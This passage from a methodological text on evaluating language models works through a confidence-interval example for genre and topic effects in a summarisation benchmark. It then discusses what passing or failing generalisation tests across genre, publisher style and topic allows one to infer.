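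A nested benchmark could easily miss this. If it varied topic only within news, it would estimate the topic effect at 2 points. If its forum posts were about football, it would estimate the genre effect at 12 points, which includes the effect of a change of topic. Using raw scores would raise that estimate to 16, the full fall from 30 to 14, because 4 of those points reflect the greater difficulty of the forum posts.

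Now suppose the table shows averages over four repetitions, each with a different newspaper and a different forum. The last row gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated as the mean ± 3.18 · s/√4, where s is the standard deviation of the four values and 3.18 is the usual multiplier for a sample of four.

| Newspaper and forum | Genre effect | Topic effect | Genre minus topic | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
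| First pair | 3 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Second pair | 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Third pair | 9 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Fourth pair | 13 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Mean | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 95% interval | 1.4 to 14.6 | 2.7 to 5.3 | −1.4 to 9.4 | −3.5 to 11.5 |

Both effects are probably real, since neither interval includes zero. The interaction could be due to chance. Although genre's average effect is twice as large as topic's, the data don't establish that genre matters more. The surest way to narrow these intervals is to add more newspapers and forums. The topic interval applies only to crime and football, because every repetition used those two topics.

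### What a pass or a failure permits one to infer

**Genre.** A large performance loss shows that training on one genre did not prepare the model for the other. If the loss disappears once the prompt specifies the length and form of the summary, the model probably just did not know what length and form were expected. If the loss remains and the reference model does well, the model more likely has trouble with the texts themselves. A small loss shows that the skill carried over from the fine-tuning genre or was already there from pretraining. Distinguishing between these two explanations requires controlling the pretraining data, as Myntti and colleagues did.

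At the style level, a lower score on a new publisher is weak evidence that the model misunderstood the articles, because editors at different publishers may summarise differently. Passing the test is informative only if the reference model improved a lot when trained on the new publisher, which BART did not do on *The Washington Post*.

**Topic.** A drop in performance on a new topic suggests that the model relied on topical words or lacked knowledge that the new topic required. Good performance is weak evidence of generalisation if the training and test topics overlap, as in authorship tests with topic leakage, and it may not extend to more distant topics. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) tuned models to reproduce how groups of people answer survey questions. The models' success on other topics depended on how those topics were related to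 the training topic, for example how politics is related to trust in institutions.

Even if a model passes at every level, the tested combinations of genre, style and topic may all have been common in its pretraining data. The result also covers only the ability tested. Some of Jo's models generalised well to new survey questions but lost some of their ability to write creatively, which a benchmark of survey questions alone would not have detected.
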